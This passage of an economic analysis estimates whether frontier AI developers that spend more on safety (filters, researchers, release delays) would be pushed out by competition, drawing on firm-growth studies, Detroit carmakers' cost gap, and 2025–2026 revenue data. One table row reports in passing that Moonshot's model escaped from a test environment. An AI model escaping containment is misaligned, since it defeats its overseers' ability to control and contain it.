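The biggest problem is the size of the industries and firms studied. Bottazzi and colleagues kept only industries with at least 100 firms in every year, with an exception for motor vehicles. In the four-country study, a "large" firm has 250 or more employees, and the median large firm in the US data had about 2,200. Productivity explained less of the variance in growth among large firms than among small ones in the UK (9 per cent against 16) and the US (13 against 19). It explained about the same share for both groups in France, and more among large firms in Germany.

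*Scalable versus Productive Technologies* reports that productivity rises with a firm's revenue up to the 90th percentile, then levels off and falls sharply among the very largest firms. Those firms stand out instead for their ability to expand without losing much efficiency. If the same is true of AI developers, the ability to turn ten times the computing power into ten times the business may matter far more than a slightly lower cost per unit.

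The evidence is mixed on whether concentration weakens selection. Among the US start-ups, productivity explained slightly less of the variance in growth in concentrated sectors (about 17 per cent) than in less concentrated ones (20 per cent). It explained only 11 per cent in high-tech sectors, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024), however, argues that industries with strong economies of scale have both fewer firms and stronger selection. Average productivity in those industries is further above that of the weakest tenth of firms, which the paper takes as a sign that firms must be more productive to survive. This evidence is indirect, because a wide gap could equally mean that weak firms are surviving. The paper also finds that high markups (prices well above cost) weaken selection. Frontier AI has large economies of scale, so the strength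 of selection there may depend on whether markups stay high.

The industry's age may matter too. The start-up study cites research by Esteve Pérez and co-authors, who found that productivity protects firms from closure only in the late phase of a product's life, when rivals compete mainly on efficiency. In a young industry, having a product people want matters more. A safety cost that is harmless in 2026 could therefore become a burden once frontier models are mature and nearly identical.

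### Detroit's cost gap

None of these samples follows a few giants for decades, so the history of the US car market is a useful supplement. At the start of the 1980s, General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler dominated that market, but Toyota, Honda and Nissan could build cars far more cheaply. Analysts at the time commonly put the Japanese cost advantage at $1,500 to $2,000 on a small car, perhaps a quarter of its price. In 1986, GM's assembly plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours of labour per car and Toyota's in Takaoka needed 16, according to *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) by James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos.

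This was a much larger handicap than a cost gap of a few per cent, and the American companies had some version of it for more than 25 years. GM's share of the US market fell from about 45 per cent in 1980 to about 22 per cent in 2008, shrinking by roughly 2.5 per cent a year. Costs were only part of the reason, because Japanese cars were also more reliable and used less fuel. GM would probably have shrunk faster without protection. Japan limited its car exports to the US from 1981 to 1994, and a 25 per cent tariff on imported light trucks protected Detroit's most profitable products.

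Copying closed much of the gap in labour hours per car. In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened a closed GM plant in Fremont, California, under Toyota's management, and Womack and co-authors found that it soon needed only 19 hours per car. GM was slow to spread the lesson to its other plants. But by 2007, according to the Harbour Report, an annual survey of car plants, Chrysler had matched Toyota in labour hours per vehicle. The remaining cost gap came mainly from wages and retirees' health care. A 2007 union agreement began to move the health-care costs off the companies' books and allowed lower pay for new staff.

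Then car sales collapsed in the financial crisis. GM and Chrysler went bankrupt in 2009, and government money kept both in business while the courts cut their debts and the union accepted further concessions. Ford avoided bankruptcy, largely because it had borrowed about $23 billion in 2006, before credit became scarce. Costs had weakened all three companies, but which of them needed rescuing depended on how much cash they had. Chrysler failed even though it had by then matched Toyota's labour hours and Ford was slightly behind.

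Smaller companies didn't last as long. American Motors, the fourth-largest US carmaker, faced the same Japanese competition as GM with far fewer resources, and Chrysler bought it in 1987. GM had similar problems but a much larger business to shrink. It didn't go bankrupt until 2009, and it still sells cars today.

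## The size of safety costs and of shocks among frontier AI firms

Detroit carmakers' cost disadvantage was perhaps a quarter of the price of a small car. AI developers have published safety costs that are mostly much smaller, and their fortunes have swung much more widely than GM's.

### What safety measures cost

The best-measured safety cost is that of filters, which are separate programs that check a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that its first filters raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that refuses only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline filter that reads question and answer together. That baseline differs from the original filter, but even if it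 cost twice as much to run, the later system would add only about 1.2 per cent to computing costs.

These figures are even smaller as a share of a company's total spending. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. If half of that computing served customers and the filters covered all of it, the first filters would have cost about $870 million, or 7 per cent of operating expenses. The later ones, at 1.2 per cent of that computing cost, would cost $44 million, or a third of one per cent of operating expenses.

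Safety researchers also cost these companies little relative to their total spending. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people there still worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, down from about 30. If each cost $2 million a year, a generous guess, the group would have cost $32 million. OpenAI's total costs that year were $12.48 billion, according to a Chinese report on its audited accounts (杨, 2026, *OpenAI财务数据*). The researchers' pay would therefore have been about a quarter of one per cent of the total, though this leaves out their computing power.

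Computing power for safety research could cost far more. In 2023 OpenAI promised its long-term safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune later reported that the team never received it. OpenAI's research budget in 2025 was $19.18 billion. Spending a fifth of a budget that size on safety would cost $3.8 billion, or 11 per cent of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in total that year.

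Some measures cost capability instead of money. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
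| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up about a sixth of its improvement on this test and fell behind DeepSeek, but most customers don't buy a model to break into software. On a test of coding agents, Moonshot's released model scored 65.7 per cent, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Only the released version of Moonshot's model has a coding score, so the cuts may have lowered that score a little too.

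Delay is harder to dismiss. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026 amounts to about 1.6 points. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the typical leading model since early 2024 has stayed at the top of the index for only about seven weeks, so a six-week delay would use up most of such a lead.

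Turning customers away cost Anthropic little directly. Its contract with the US defence department was worth at most $200 million, or 0.6 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The government's retaliation was potentially far more expensive, but it was much less predictable, so it is better treated as a shock than a steady cost.

### Only the difference counts

A safety cost puts a developer at a disadvantage only to the extent that it exceeds what its rivals spend on the same thing. All the leading developers pay people to rate their models' answers, partly because customers like the result, and all have commercial reasons to stop thieves from copying their models. OpenAI has run its own filters against biological misuse since 2025, so Anthropic's filters are only partly an extra cost. If filters take 0.4 per cent of one company's spending and 0.3 per cent of another's,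 the first company's disadvantage is 0.1 percentage points.

The most careful firm's extra spending is probably between 1 and 5 per cent of its budget. The filters and the researchers account for less than 1 per cent, and the rest is an allowance for testing, computing power and work that companies don't publish. Anthropic's delay would add to this, because its rivals did not stop when it did.

### From a cost to slower growth

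Suppose a developer's growth is proportional to what it spends on growing. A firm that diverts 5 per cent of its budget to safety then grows 5 per cent less than it otherwise would, not five percentage points less. If its rivals' revenue triples every year, they grow by 1.10 a year on the logarithmic scale of the earlier calculations, and 5 per cent of that is a large cost gap of 0.055.

This rule could overstate or understate how much the careful firm loses. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 but had revenue of only $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors paid for the difference, and a company that can raise a little more from them need not grow more slowly. But if the careful firm passes its costs on to customers, it may lose more than the rule implies. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*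 (Forlini, 2026) reports that software engineers turned increasingly to OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts.

Unlike a budget cost, a constant delay makes a firm smaller without slowing its growth. If a careful firm always releases its models six weeks after it could have, its revenue at any time is what it would otherwise have been six weeks earlier. In a market that triples every year, that makes the firm 12 per cent smaller than an otherwise equal rival. Delays slow a firm's growth only if they keep getting longer. If the firm fell a further six weeks behind every year, its cost gap would be about 0.13.

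### How far revenue has swung

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Forlini. OpenAI's rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue therefore grew twelvefold in 2025 and OpenAI's grew three-and-a-half-fold, which more than tripled Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

Annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, shows how uneven this was. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI (2025) and from Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). OpenAI's last figure comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and Anthropic's is the $81 billion given earlier.

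| Date | Anthropic ($bn a year) | OpenAI ($bn a year) | Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| August 2025 | 5 | 13 | 0.38 |
| January 2026 | 9 | 21 | 0.43 |
| August 2026 | 65 | 40 | 1.6 |
| End of November 2026 | 81 | 50 | 1.6 |

Parekh's scoreboard put OpenAI at about $70 billion in November. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the three months to September, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic also books the whole price while OpenAI books only its own share, as You and Bye explain. This inflates Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI, but it distorts the growth figures only if the share of cloud sales changes.

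The four changes in the last column can be used to estimate s, the volatility of relative size. If neither firm had a lasting growth advantage and every change was luck, s would be about 1.0. If Anthropic's average advantage over the whole period was lasting and only the departures from that average were luck, s would be about 0.7, or 0.9 with Parekh's figure for OpenAI. All three estimates are well above the 0.4 that earlier examples used for a pair of ordinary US companies.

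Forecast errors provide a check on s, because a company's own forecast should already account for its skill. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in the two months to the end of November, and that its results for the quarter were running nearly 20 per cent below its projections. If both firms typically missed by 20 per cent a quarter, in either direction, s would be about 0.6. OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue target of $10 billion by 31 per cent, which suggests an s of about 0.4.

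Anthropic's forecast was off by far more. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company expected annualised revenue of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion at best. Its annualised revenue reached three times the higher figure. An s between 0.5 and 1 therefore seems reasonable for these two firms.

### First place changes hands less often than it seems

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder reports that the top model has changed 17 times since a Claude model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. But many of those changes were between two models from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and o1.

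The lead changed less often when counted by company. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led for more than nine-tenths of the time from the start of 2025 to June 2026. Google led for the rest, which was 16 days in the spring of 2025 and 23 days that November and December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported, and gave Anthropic its first lead since 2024. Epoch's later scores reverse the order, with 161.3 for OpenAI's model and 161.0 for Anthropic's. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two models were effectively tied.

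Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the spring of 2026, while OpenAI was still first on the capability index. A small lead in capability is therefore a poor guide to which firm is growing faster, and a firm can lose first place on the index for a few weeks without suffering much.

### Events that hit one firm at a time

| Date | Firm | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman | Over 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave; he returned within five days |
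| April 2025 | Meta | Its Llama 4 models disappointed users | About a year until Meta had a competitive model again |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | It settled a copyright case over pirated books | $1.5 billion, a third of that year's revenue |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology | Revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026 |
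| July and August 2026 | Moonshot | The White House accused it of using banned chips, and its model escaped from a test environment | It released a stronger model in October |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | Customers disliked several of its models | Quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 per cent |
| October and November 2026 | OpenAI | Revenue stopped growing | Nearly 20 per cent below its projections |

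The most publicized events often had little effect on revenue. The federal order against Anthropic had no visible effect on its total sales. The copyright settlement was also a small burden. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) records a first payment of $450 million in August, when the company was taking in that much every two and a half days.

Anthropic's weak third quarter was a bigger shock. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion. Revenue would have been $28 billion if the previous quarter's growth had continued. That wasn't a safe assumption, but the 40 per cent shortfall shows how much can change in three months. By comparison, a safety cost of 5 per cent of spending would reduce a quarter's revenue by about 1.4 per cent. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with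 its rivals', and mentions claims that demand is always weaker in the summer. Seasonal weakness can't fully explain the slowdown, because OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent in the same quarter.

Ordinary purchasing decisions can cost a firm more than its safety budget. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent in that quarter, largely because it had bought computing power under expensive short-term contracts. Price cuts and discounts cost another $600 million, or 3.5 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Each of these losses is about as large as the whole range of plausible safety costs.

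Losing a single customer could do similar damage. Dina reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. If those two spent about the same amount, losing one would have cut the company's sales by roughly 12 per cent.

### Who has entered and left

A developer counts as a frontier firm here if its best released model is within seven points of the top score on the Epoch index. Seven points is about six months of progress.

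| Date | First place | Also at the frontier | Nearest outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | None had yet matched GPT-4 | Anthropic and Google |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI (143) | Probably none | Anthropic and Google |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI (155) | Google (153), Anthropic (150) | xAI (147) |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic (161) | Google (155), Meta (155) | Alibaba (153) |

The first two rows are less certain than the others. GPT-4 and o1 each started so far ahead that OpenAI was briefly the only firm at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index in June 2024 with 130 points, but o1 reached 143 that December, which put Anthropic outside the limit. Anthropic was not widely seen as failing, and it was back within the limit a year later. The last row is also less certain, because Meta qualifies by only about a quarter of a point.

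Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

Meta is one of two developers that have dropped out of the frontier for longer than a few months. It had come close to the leaders in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, but its Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, hired Scale's chief executive and rebuilt its own research group. Its Muse Spark model brought it back to the frontier a year later. Few companies could afford such a recovery, which illustrates how reserves protect a firm from bad luck.

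xAI, Elon Musk's company, drew level with OpenAI's o3 in July 2025 but was nearly eight points behind the leader by the end of the year. Its Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, was 12 points behind the best models of that June. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, which can't have helped. xAI did not close, though. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it, and Dina reports that it has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity worth up to $84.5 billion.

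Inflection AI, which never led the index, came closest to closing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Inflection's chatbot had brought in little revenue, and its models were expensive to train.

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, five developers spent some time at or near the frontier, for a total of about 13 firm-years (one firm there for one year is one firm-year). There were two lasting departures, so a given place opened up about once every six or seven years on average. With so little data, the true average could be anywhere from two to fifty years. None of the five closed, but the true closure rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent a year.

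Safety costs had little to do with either departure. Meta and xAI were not known for spending more on safety than their rivals, so their departures can't show how a firm that does spend more would fare in the market.

### How long the gap would take to show

As calculated earlier, a cost gap g takes (s/g)² years to match the accumulated noise. The next table applies this formula to frontier AI. The second column shows what share of its budget a firm would have to divert to safety to produce each gap, if its rivals' revenue triples every year.

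| Cost gap (g) | Share of budget | Years if s = 0.5 | Years if s = 0.7 | Years if s = 1 | Chance of being ahead after 5 years (s = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% | 2,500 | 4,900 | 10,000 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 100 | 196 | 400 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 6 | 12 | 25 | 26% |

Real firms that spend an extra 1 to 5 per cent on safety fall in the first two rows. If s is between 0.5 and 1, the effect of selection would take more than 80 years to become distinguishable from noise. A firm that fell a further six weeks behind its rivals every year would be between the second and third rows, and the wait would be about 30 years if s is 0.7. To reach the third row, it would have to add nine or ten weeks of delay every year. That much delay is conceivable for a company that takes pausing seriously, and the market could then plausibly remove it within a few years.

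These estimates are very uncertain because s is estimated from only four changes in the relative size of two companies. If those changes came from a normal distribution, the data would be compatible with any s from 0.4 to 2.7. For a gap of 0.05, the wait could be from 65 to 2,800 years. Even 65 years is a long time for an industry whose main product is four years old, but the data cover only one pair of firms over less than two years. Google and Meta are harder to include because most of their revenue comes from advertising.

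Growth this fast will not last, but slower growth would not necessarily speed up selection. The researchers You and Bye expect growth to fall eventually to the 20 to 30 per cent a year of mature technology companies. At 25 per cent a year, a firm that diverted 5 per cent of its budget would have a cost gap of only 0.011. If both firms' volatility also fell to the 12 per cent that Gabaix reports for the largest US firms, the wait would be about 230 years, compared with about 160 today.

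### More rounds, rising costs and skill

Model generations last months, so AI firms might go through as much competition in two years as carmakers do in twenty. But shorter generations do not by themselves make the market eliminate a costlier firm sooner, because the cost gap and the variance per generation shrink in the same proportion.

The objection is stronger if each new model brings its own safety cost. Suppose each release reduces the careful firm's relative size by 1 per cent, and releases come every seven weeks. The yearly gap is then 0.074 and the wait is 89 years, again with s at 0.7. The objection is strongest if each release also erases some of the luck from earlier ones. If half of the accumulated luck faded every year while a yearly gap of 0.05 kept building up, the wait would be only 16 years.

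Leads on the Epoch index fade this way because rivals usually match a new model within weeks. Revenue leads have lasted longer so far. Anthropic kept its lead over OpenAI through a poor quarter, and its relative size was the same in November as in August. A race with a single finish would be different, as the two-month example showed.

A more serious possibility is that safety costs grow with capability, since a more powerful model may need longer tests, stronger security and more monitoring. If the gap started at 0.01 and rose by 0.01 every year, it would be distinguishable from the noise after 27 years instead of 4,900. The evidence is mixed. The cost of filters fell steeply between their first and second generations, and Leike found that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT did not depend on model size. But Anthropic's delay came with its most capable models. If delays are the part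 of the cost that grows, today's small budgets are a poor guide to the gap in 2030.

Finally, much of what looks like noise in firms' growth may be skill. Outsiders partly foresaw Anthropic's rise. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since first reaching $1 billion annualised, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that the two firms' revenues would be equal in mid-2026. They were about equal by the end of March. A simple extrapolation would be unlikely to come so close if growth were pure luck.

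Allowing for differences in skill does not strengthen the argument that cost decides, however. It can lower s; removing Anthropic's average advantage cut the estimate from 1.0 to 0.7. But a lasting difference in skill accumulates every year, as a cost gap does, so the cost gap never catches up with a larger skill gap. Suppose differences in skill are typically worth 0.5 a year in relative growth, and the careful firm is as likely as its rival to be the more skilful. With a cost gap of 0.05, the careful firm would have a 46 per cent chance of ending up ahead, even if they competed forever.
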